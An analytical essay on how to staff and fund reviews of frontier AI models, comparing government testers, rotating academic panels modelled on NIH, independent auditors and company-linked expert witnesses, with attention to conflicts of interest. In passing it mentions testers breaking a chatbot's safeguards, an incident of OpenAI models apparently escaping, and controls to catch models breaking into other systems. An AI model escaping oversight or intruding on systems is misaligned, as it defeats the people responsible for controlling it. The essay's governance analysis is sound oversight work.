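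How much this matters depends on what the staff review. Someone testing whether a finished model will help with a cyberattack needs current skill at attacking models, which comes from working on each new release. Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But a reviewer judging whether a proposed training run is dangerous has to understand methods that may exist only inside one company. In-house staff would need regular briefings from the labs or a steady flow of recent recruits to keep up with these methods.

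Relying on recent recruits brings back the problem of conflicts of interest. People on a two-year tour of duty will soon need another job, and the companies they test are the obvious employers. Evidence on regulators in other industries who later joined the companies they had regulated could help show how much this affects their judgment. A long cooling-off period would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but would also make the post less attractive to anyone who planned to return to industry.

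Supporters can point out that the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so its staff don't seem afraid of embarrassing future employers. Finding flaws may even help testers get hired, because companies want people who can do it. But the institute has no regulatory power, and it usually reports problems to companies so that they can fix them. A recommendation to delay a release would cost a company much more than a list of flaws, and we can't tell from the institute's record whether its staff would be as willing to make one.

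### Political pressure

Public employees are independent of companies but answer to politicians, and in 2026 the White House took more control of the American center. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. The center also seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but the tests seem to have had little effect on that decision.

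Members of both parties objected to the limits on publishing. In a June letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna complained in August that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had told it to do so where appropriate. Some publishing continued, including a joint British and American assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which NIST released in July.

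In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The news site The Information reported the plan, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

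ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change that Reuters described. Critics feared that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Neither report gave an example of a changed result, but with publication halted, outsiders would find it hard to tell if there had been one.

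Others told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The British institute gives this argument some support. It is part of a government department, and until September its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet it continued to publish. Contact with political leaders can help technical staff be heard, provided those leaders can't suppress the results. But the institute also keeps much of its research private, and a less friendly government might restrict it further.

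Supporters of permanent staff generally answer that Congress should protect the center by law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in June, would write the center's role into statute and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or take away its duties. The bill wouldn't necessarily have saved Burns's job. Protecting the director would also require a fixed term and limits on the grounds for dismissal, and American presidents have often fought such limits in court.

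## The case for rotating academic panels

A government could review frontier AI without a permanent agency by asking working scientists to serve part-time, for a fixed term or a single case, and then return to their own research. Supporters say this would keep a board's knowledge current, because a professor who experiments with models every week doesn't need a briefing on the field. It would also spread influence across many people. A company that won over one set of reviewers would have to start again when their terms ended, so turnover could help prevent capture, in which reviewers gradually come to serve the industry they oversee.

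The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on this approach to judge which medical research deserves public money. Each year, more than 25,000 outside scientists help it review nearly 90,000 applications, according to 27unihted's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a critical account by anonymous current and former NIH workers.

### How an NIH study section works

NIH calls its review panels study sections. A standing section's regular members serve four-year terms and typically meet three times a year. Temporary members join when an application needs expertise that the regulars lack. The Code of Federal Regulations generally limits federal employees to a quarter of any panel. Reviewers receive $200 for each day of meetings, after dozens of hours of unpaid reading.

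A permanent NIH employee, the scientific review officer, recruits the reviewers and checks them for conflicts. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. At least three reviewers read each application, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9.
2. The section discusses roughly the better-scoring half of the applications.
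3. After each discussion, all the reviewers give a final score, including those who weren't assigned to the application. NIH averages these scores.
4. The NIH institute that would pay for the research weighs the result against its own priorities and decides whether to fund it.

According to the Center for Scientific Review, the NIH office that runs the panels, the review officer looks for scores that are out of line with the rest before the meeting, and the chair makes the section discuss any remaining differences, to stop one person dominating. Averaging also limits each person's influence, since with 40 people scoring, a reviewer who switched from the best score to the worst would move the average by only 0.2 points. But an assigned reviewer can have much more influence by persuading colleagues who haven't read the application closely.

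### Who has to leave, and when

NIH guidance, last updated in November 2026, separates conflicts that keep a reviewer out of the whole meeting from those that affect one application. People can't serve at all if they have a major role in a project under review or would profit directly from its funding. They can serve, but must leave the room for a particular application, if they:

- received more than $10,000 from the applicant in the past year, for example in fees or stock
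- work at the same institution as a key person on the project, or recently interviewed there
- worked or published with a key person in the past three years
- supervised a key person, or studied under one, in the past ten years
- wrote a letter supporting the application.

Reviewers declare these ties before the meeting. They can't read, discuss or score the application in question, and in an online meeting the officer moves them to a virtual waiting room until the discussion ends. Afterwards they certify that they took no part. NIH is stricter with contracts, where any conflict keeps a reviewer out of the entire meeting.

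A study section loses little when a member leaves the room, because each meeting covers so many applications. In *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, Jacobson (2026), the acting head of the review office, gave figures for 379 meetings that a government shutdown had cancelled. They averaged about 71 applications and 40 reviewers per meeting. At a meeting of that size, a reviewer who steps out for three applications can still help with the other 68, and dozens of colleagues remain to assess the three.

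An AI board might have ten members and review models from six companies. If each company submitted the same number of cases, a member with ties to two of them would be recused from a third of the cases. Each recusal might also leave the board without its only expert on the method under review.

### Small fields

A field can be so small that every qualified reviewer has worked with the applicants or competes with them. Under NIH rules, an application from a review section's own member goes to another qualified section or to a special emphasis panel, made up entirely of temporary members recruited for that meeting. NIH does this because people who meet regularly may not be objective as a group about one of their own, even if that person leaves the room.

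NIH also avoids excluding people for weak ties. Working in the same scientific area doesn't count as a conflict, and neither does having co-written a review article or a paper with very many authors. An AI board would need a similar exemption, since a paper introducing a new model can list hundreds of people who have barely met.

If that still leaves too few reviewers, a senior official can grant a waiver. NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) allows this only if there is no other practical way to get competent advice and the conflict is too minor to threaten the integrity of that advice. The review officer must explain the case in writing, and the senior official must approve it before the meeting. This seems a good model for AI boards, because it makes officials look for another expert before they accept a conflicted one.

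Despite these arrangements, Jennie Spotila asked on a patient-advocacy site what would stop reviewers of research on the illness ME from blocking competitors' applications or favoring their friends. Richard Nakamura, then head of NIH's review office, replied that officers and chairs learn to spot a reviewer whose judgments differ from the others'. NIH doesn't publish its decisions on individual conflicts, so patients couldn't check how it had handled them.

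Nakamura's safeguard works best when several people understand the application. If a panel has only one specialist, an unusual score may come from a grudge or from a flaw in the application that only the specialist noticed, and the other members can't easily tell which. The economist Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers were both biased and better informed when judging work close to their own.

### Whether turnover prevents capture

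NIH's experience gives some support to limiting how long people serve. Jacobson reported that over 12 years, 95.8% of reviewers attended no more than 36 meetings, while 0.5% attended 73 or more. NIH found review tampering disproportionately often among reviewers with very high service. Jacobson gave no number of cases, and frequent reviewers have more chances to cheat and to get caught, so this is weak evidence that long service corrupts people. But the attendance figures do show that a few reviewers gained a great deal of influence in a system meant to spread it.

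NIH has since almost eliminated such heavy service. It has also brought in younger scientists. Full professors fell from 73.5% of appointed members in 2019 to 45.5% in 2024, as the share of associate and assistant professors rose. Newer researchers may know recent methods better, though they have more to lose by offending a senior colleague.

Changing the members doesn't guarantee that a panel covers the right subjects. NIH also re-examines the scope of each study section every five years, according to the Center for Scientific Review's *Evaluating Panel Quality in Review (ENQUIRE)*. That interval may be too long for an AI board, since one set up just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not have its scope reviewed until late 2027.

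NIH also depends on permanent staff to make rotation work. After the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, its 465 review officers took about two weeks to reschedule 567 meetings involving 18,900 reviewers. Without a permanent office, an academic panel would have nobody to find replacements, track conflicts of interest or remember what the last panel had learned.

Even a well-organized panel may be too slow for some AI decisions. Professors who meet three times a year couldn't have intervened in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which left only a few days to act, though they could have set rules beforehand for when staff must stop a test.

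### Changes at NIH in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, NIH had 24 review offices. That March, it announced that the Center for Scientific Review would take over all first-stage review, and the change was complete by June. NIH expected to save more than $65 million a year, according to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (2025), but critics feared job losses and political influence. Reed (2026), in *One Year Later*, defended the change as a way to make review cheaper and more consistent. The 23 offices other than the Center had handled about 23% of applications with about half of NIH's review staff.

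That comparison exaggerates the savings if the smaller offices had harder cases. 27unihted argued that they did, because they handled large projects that needed specialized reviewers and closer attention to conflicts. 27unihted also said many experienced staff left instead of moving. NIH says most review staff transferred and that it is recruiting reviewers who served on the old panels. It also plans 52 new standing sections to handle the extra applications.

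After the shutdown, NIH cut the share of applications that reviewers discuss from about half to a third as an emergency measure. The old level was expected to return in the new fiscal year, but NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) kept the share at 30–35% for the January 2027 round, which already had more than 35,000 applications. Applications in the middle third can still receive funding without any discussion. An AI board with a growing caseload might make the same compromise, and would then lose the discussion in which one member can correct another's mistake.

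Before 2025, NIH reviewers' opinion of a project's methods affected its overall score far more than their opinion of its importance. NIH then introduced a form that combined significance and innovation into a single score for importance, and told reviewers that this score should limit the best overall score a project could get. In the first round under the new form, importance had nearly as much influence as methods. Some of that shift reflects reviewers following instructions, but it suggests that the questions a board asks its reviewers can matter as much as its choice of reviewers. A form that dealt mainly with a company's testing methods could lead reviewers to neglect how much damage a failure would cause.

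In August 2026 NIH asked for comments on the most contested proposal, under which reviewers would keep scoring applications but applicants, NIH program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would no longer see the final scores. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that these people would learn only which broad category an application fell into. Officials could then choose a weaker project within the top category, and no one could see that they had passed over a better one.

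Rotation protects a panel from capture by the people it reviews but does little to stop politicians from sidelining it. NIH leaders, for example, want to rely less on numerical scores, which can't reliably separate two applications of similar quality. But Nakamura estimated in Good Morning America that institutes used to depart from the priority order for fewer than 5% of grants. If the plan goes ahead, scientists will still review applications, but officials will have much more freedom to decide which ones to fund.

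### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University set up a panel in 2020 to consider how AI research could harm society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers applying to a Stanford AI institute for money had to describe in writing their project's risks and how they would reduce them. After the institute had chosen the projects it wanted to fund, at least two professors read each proposal, including one from the project's broad field and one from a different field, such as philosophy or history.

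The professors rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying projects. Its chairs then worked with the researchers on changes. The institute released the money only after this process ended, though it kept the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the small projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Researchers from 23 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the process had influenced their design. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question.

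These results show that professors from different fields can find problems that applicants miss, but not that the projects became safer, because Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on what researchers said about their own work. Some of those researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The panel supported every proposal, which could mean that it fixed the problems or that it was reluctant to turn down colleagues.

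Stanford's panelists reviewed people at their own university. NIH rules would generally bar an engineering professor from reviewing an application from the same engineering school. Stanford kept the first comments anonymous to protect working relationships, but anonymity doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realized its tool could help someone design poisons. Panelists asked for stronger safeguards, but when the researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, they found the existing guidance inadequate. The mixed academic panel had recognized the danger but had no solution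 ready, and it then began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 allow the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them through an open call, based on their scientific or technical expertise. They don't have to be academics, but they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, publish a declaration of interests and take no instructions from anyone.

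The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then investigate using its formal powers. Panel members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model. They must keep what they learn confidential.

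The panel can't stop a model or make the Commission do so, but its alerts give outside scientists a formal way to start an investigation. The scientists must first notice a danger, though, and they don't automatically see companies' internal tests. They may have to raise a suspicion before they can get the information that would confirm it.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess evidence for governments. The panel doesn't approve or test models. The secretary-general shortlisted candidates and member states appointed the members, who serve in a personal capacity.

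The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel hadn't shown its independence from companies or governments. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. It also warned about companies assessing their own models, yet it relied heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them.

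Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence of capture, but they complained that readers couldn't check for it. They wanted the panel to publish members' interests and show where members disagreed, and they called for a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for recusal. They also proposed pooling donations so that no government's money was tied to a particular piece of work. Finally, they wanted to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy goals. The article disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

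Publishing panel members' declarations of interest seems the easiest of these changes. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Before the UN settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a stricter rule for its most influential members. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts would have no direct ties to industry or government. Working groups of similar size could each include up to three people with industry ties. This would give the panel some inside knowledge without letting company-linked experts draft the main annual report.

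### Academics' ties to AI companies

The argument for academic panels is weaker if the academics depend on AI companies, and some are employed by them. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin is also the paid chief scientist of Sony AI, according to a disclosure in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), a paper about an AI course. The university approved the arrangement under its policy on objectivity in research, but that doesn't settle whether someone in such a post could fairly review Sony or one of its competitors. NIH rules would remove a Sony employee from a Sony case but don't list working for a competitor as a common conflict. The EU's requirement of independence from any AI provider would probably exclude the person altogether.

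Former students create less obvious ties. Stanford's 2024 *AI Index Report* found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, while 20% stayed in academia. At that rate, a professor who supervised two graduates a year would have about 14 former students in industry after a decade. Only some would work at frontier companies, but NIH's ten-year rule would apply whenever one of them had a major role in the project under review. An AI board would have to decide who counts as a key person on a model built by hundreds of employees.

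Company money can also reach a professor indirectly. The regulation behind NIH's rules covers financial benefits to the reviewer and to the reviewer's close colleagues and recent students. If an AI board copied it, a company fellowship worth more than $10,000 to one doctoral student could disqualify the student's supervisor from that company's cases. Donated computing is harder to classify. NIH's definition lists fees, stock and "other financial benefit", which might include free credits or early access to a model.

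A board could ask candidates to declare all of these ties and put a market value on any free computing. That would let it find people with smaller conflicts. But a professor who refuses companies' computers and models, though more independent, may have less of the current, hands-on knowledge that makes working scientists attractive to the board.

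## The case for independent evaluation organizations

Supporters of independent evaluation organizations want full-time specialists who work for neither the government nor an AI company, because professors on a part-time panel have other jobs and government testers answer to politicians. The most detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that outside organizations use companies' unpublished information to check whether the companies' claims about safety and security are true and whether their practices meet accepted standards.

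Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. Others are academics or work for policy institutes. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

### Combining scarce skills

A thorough review requires testing a model, judging whether thieves could steal its weights, and checking whether managers follow their own safety rules. Hardly anyone can do all three. An organization can hire for each skill and subcontract what it lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. A large accounting firm could examine a company's management while a small specialist group tested its models.

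Under the proposal, a lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report. The other experts could then work on narrow questions for several audits a year, which makes better use of rare skills than a seat on a single board. People with conflicts of interest could also contribute. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but would let recent lab employees serve as subcontractors on specific technical points.

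Brundage and colleagues accept that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. These groups mostly test models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

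The paper sets out four levels of audit, with stricter rules for auditors as the level rises. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level of assurance | Who audits | Conditions on the auditors | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One organization or a small team, usually for a few weeks | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Accredited organizations, over several months | Cooling-off periods, income from a range of clients, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
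| 3: high | Several accredited auditors, over several years | Stricter financial disclosure, and payment from someone other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Accredited lead auditors with many subcontractors, probably alongside governments | Possibly security clearances and members from several countries | Several million dollars a year |

The best evaluations in early 2026 reached only level 1, where auditors largely take the company's word and would miss deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to move to level 2 soon. They considered level 3 very difficult at best with current methods, and level 4 infeasible.

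### Rules for audit organizations

Accountants and other auditors work under rules meant to keep them independent, and Brundage and colleagues want to adapt several of these for AI. The hardest to adapt is a limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, because there are very few frontier AI companies. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If a firm audited all six companies that have promised the White House an external auditor, earned the same from each and had no other income, each client would supply about 17% of its revenue.

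If an organization could get no more than 10% of its revenue from any one client, it would need total revenue of at least $10 million to charge one company $1 million for an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit than usual. An audit firm could also stay under the usual limit by taking on clients outside frontier AI, but this would favor large accounting and cybersecurity firms over the small groups that know the models best.

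They also want auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, so that nobody judges safeguards they helped design. This separation may be hard to maintain in AI testing, because an evaluator who finds a flaw will often be the best person to explain how to fix it, and may later have to judge whether the fix worked.

Standard contracts would be easier to introduce. Companies and evaluators usually negotiate each contract in private, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. A company can therefore look for an evaluator who will accept a narrow scope or give up the right to publish. Standard terms on access, independence and reporting would make this harder. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release, so outsiders can see some of the terms.

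The most ambitious proposal is a body to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI body would be a nonprofit that set standards, certified auditors, inspected their work and could take away their credentials. The government would have final approval of its standards. Its inspectors would also have to understand frontier AI, so it would compete for staff with the auditors, the government testers and the labs.

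### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started writing rules for themselves. Eight organizations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. It also requires that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success or failure.

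SecureBio, a member of the forum that tests models for biological risks, has explained how it follows AEF-1. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others, and its public reports disclose whether it was paid. It doesn't let developers control its research or make funding conditional on results. AEF-1 therefore seems to permit company-paid evaluation as long as the evaluator discloses it.

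SecureBio shows drafts of its reports to the developer, which can point out confidential business information but can't remove unfavorable results. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also says publicly when it had too little access to judge a model properly. To stop companies from preparing their models for the test, it keeps some tasks entirely private and compares scores on those with scores on tasks it has shared.

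These are sensible rules, but SecureBio is describing its own conduct, and AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting oversight board to check such descriptions. SecureBio also promises an independent report or statement where disclosure is "appropriate", which could let it withhold a biological finding too dangerous to publish. That exception is reasonable, but outsiders would have to trust SecureBio not to use it for findings that were merely embarrassing to a developer.

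### The White House accord

Demand for auditors rose on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
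2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the auditors and internal teams, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also described it as self-regulation.

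The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to convene the board committee by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

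As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines is also odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would check. Managers may also choose the auditor before the board committee has met, although some companies, such as OpenAI, already have a committee that could take part.

### Who can be an auditor under the accord

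The accord doesn't specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance, and would probably benefit from a rule that favored accredited firms. The criticism still seems right, because under the accord as Desai describes it, a company could hire METR, an accounting firm or the consultants who designed its controls and call any of them an external auditor.

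Desai argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who are used to examining management and evidence. Brundage and colleagues want a similar mixed team. They disagree more about who could lead it. Desai stresses accreditation and established professional standards, while Brundage and colleagues expect every auditing organization to have deep AI expertise or bring it in.

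None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by early December. Their choices will show how they interpret "independent", and any choice is likely to attract criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Those ties could be an intellectual conflict of interest that makes an evaluator too strict. An accounting firm that hopes to sell other services to the same client would have a reason to be too lenient.

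### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, is much more specific than the accord and would require two kinds of outside review.

Under the bill, any large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor would need experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the amount couldn't depend on the findings. The audit report would have to name everyone who worked on the audit and list their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor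 would have to sign it.

The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally. This is closer to a review board's work than checking compliance is, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

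These organizations would need a license from a Commerce Department official, who would first have to find that they were independent of the AI industry. They would report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts. They could subcontract parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it, as in the plan from Brundage and colleagues. Subcontractors, however, would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the license holder. Depending on how the department wrote them, those rules could exclude the recent lab employees whom Brundage and colleagues hope to use.

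Each organization would send its assessment to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend work on the model. That might be fast enough for an incident like OpenAI's escaped models, if the organization was watching internal tests closely enough to notice it.

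The bill leaves some important points to later regulations. Its sections on evaluators contain no limit on revenue from one client, no cooling-off period and no ban on consulting. They also leave unclear how an organization could be funded by fees from AI companies and still be independent of the AI industry. A strict reading might exclude METR, which gets computing credits from the labs it works with, while a loose one would let in almost anyone who could pass an ordinary conflict check.

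The incentives for the verification organizations are mixed too. An organization could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. This gives it a good reason to be strict. But the bill would protect it from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A careless organization would therefore risk its license but wouldn't have to compensate victims.

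### The problem of a paying client

The main objection to independent evaluators is that the company under review usually chooses them, often pays them and decides whether they see its next model. Brundage and colleagues, who support outside audits, warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may start to approve whatever it does, perhaps without realizing it. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries.

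Evaluators can have an incentive to please a company even if it is banned from paying for favorable results. An auditor who receives the same fee whatever the outcome may still expect to lose next year's contract after a critical report. An unpaid evaluator still needs access to the company's next model, and losing that access might be worse for a small nonprofit than losing a fee.

Supporters can reply that financial auditors have a similar problem and are still useful. But Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have more protection, because the law requires audits, contracts follow standard terms and regulators oversee the work. Frontier AI evaluation is still mostly voluntary. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop working with it, and outsiders might never find out why.

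### Other ways to pay for audits

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to avoid having the audited company pay its auditor directly, but don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Insurers could pay for audits. An insurer that covers an AI company loses money if an auditor underestimates the danger, so it wants an accurate assessment. But it cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than any policy would pay out. Some insurers have asked governments to settle whether they may exclude AI risks altogether. If insurers can exclude those risks, they will have little reason to pay for audits. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit from a larger role for insurance.

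Business customers could pay instead, particularly in fields such as medicine where a faulty model could do serious harm. They would want to know whether a product was safe for them to use, but they would have less reason to pay for a review of a dangerous experiment on a model they might never be able to buy.

An industry-wide levy or a fund run by a regulator looks more promising for a review board, because it could also cover training runs and internal use. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise about $3.3 million from that company alone, enough for about three level-2 audits at the low end of the estimated cost. An independent body would have to control the money, since an industry association might be as reluctant as a single company to pay for harsh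 reviews.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on these alternatives by the end of 2026, before the market grew much larger. Instead, six of the biggest potential clients are due to hire their own auditors by the same date. Once auditors have built their businesses around those contracts, they may resist a change in who pays them.

Even with a new source of money, the company would still control access and choose the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed organizations a legal right to the information they need, with fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that refused. But its evaluator provisions wouldn't stop a company from replacing an organization after a critical report. A regulator could assign auditors instead, though the White House's treatment of its own testing center suggests that politicians might interfere with the choice. A multi-year contract that the company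 can't end early would protect an auditor who delivered bad news, but it would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

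## The case for admitting company-linked experts in limited roles

Some knowledge about frontier AI exists only inside the companies that build it. A professor or government tester can examine a finished model, but often only a few engineers have seen how a new training method behaves at full scale. Supporters of limited roles want boards to learn from these engineers without letting them decide anything. For example, a rival company's engineer could explain a method to the board and leave before members discuss whether to allow it.

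Trey Herr, who led a cybersecurity program at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, made a similar argument at a January 2024 hearing about a federal board that investigated cyberattacks. He said that if no member had any potential conflict of interest, the board would be so disconnected from the systems it examined that its work would be "nearly meaningless" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

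The main objection is that people can influence a decision without voting on it. If nobody else in the room understands the method, the expert's explanation may determine the decision. Bodies that use conflicted experts have set different limits on what those experts may do.

### Specialists, witnesses and exceptions

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether substances cause cancer. It can admit someone with valuable knowledge and a conflict of interest as an "invited specialist". Under the rules in IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), invited specialists can join the scientific discussion, but they can't chair a meeting, draft text that describes or interprets cancer data, or take part in the final evaluation.

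IARC decides who attends and in which role. It publishes participants' names with their relevant interests and invites outsiders to report any that are missing. One 2018 entry disclosed that a drinks industry association had paid an observer's travel costs and paid the observer's employer to prepare comments.

Observers have a smaller role than invited specialists. According to IARC, they can speak only when the chair invites them, usually after a discussion of the data, and they can't draft anything. The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, complains that IARC relegates experts from outside academia and research institutes to this role. Its members make products that IARC may classify as causing cancer, so it has a reason to want more influence. But an AI board that sorted people by employer alone would have a bigger problem than IARC, because so many relevant experts work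 for companies.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, is stricter about what a conflicted expert may hear. It normally excludes anyone who works for a drug company, advises one on general matters or owns its shares. If only a few people have the necessary expertise and all of them have conflicts, the agency can invite one as an "expert witness". The witness can give written or oral testimony but can't take part in the committee's discussions or conclusions (European Medicines Agency, 2024). A witness who appears in person attends only the part of the meeting where the company is also present, and the company can ask questions.

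The agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests, along with minutes that record any restrictions on members and experts. But it doesn't count an expert witness as a member or expert of the committee, so it's unclear whether these rules cover witnesses. The European Patients' Forum (2024) welcomed the role but asked for clearer criteria for using it. The agency adopted the final policy two months later, but it still doesn't define how few experts there must be for the role to be used.

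The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, can appoint experts with relevant conflicts of interest as full committee members, who can deliberate and help write the conclusions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act allows this if the Academies determine that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. The US Food and Drug Administration also grants waivers that let advisers with known conflicts take part.

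The European witness role seems the best model for a small AI board. An IARC specialist speaks to other cancer scientists, who can challenge a weak argument. An AI board might have nobody who could do that, so an expert who stayed for the discussion could dominate it. The board should publish each witness's name, employer and financial interests.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board that mixed officials with industry experts. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. Its job was to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. The industry experts were full members and helped write the findings, except in cases where they had a conflict of interest.

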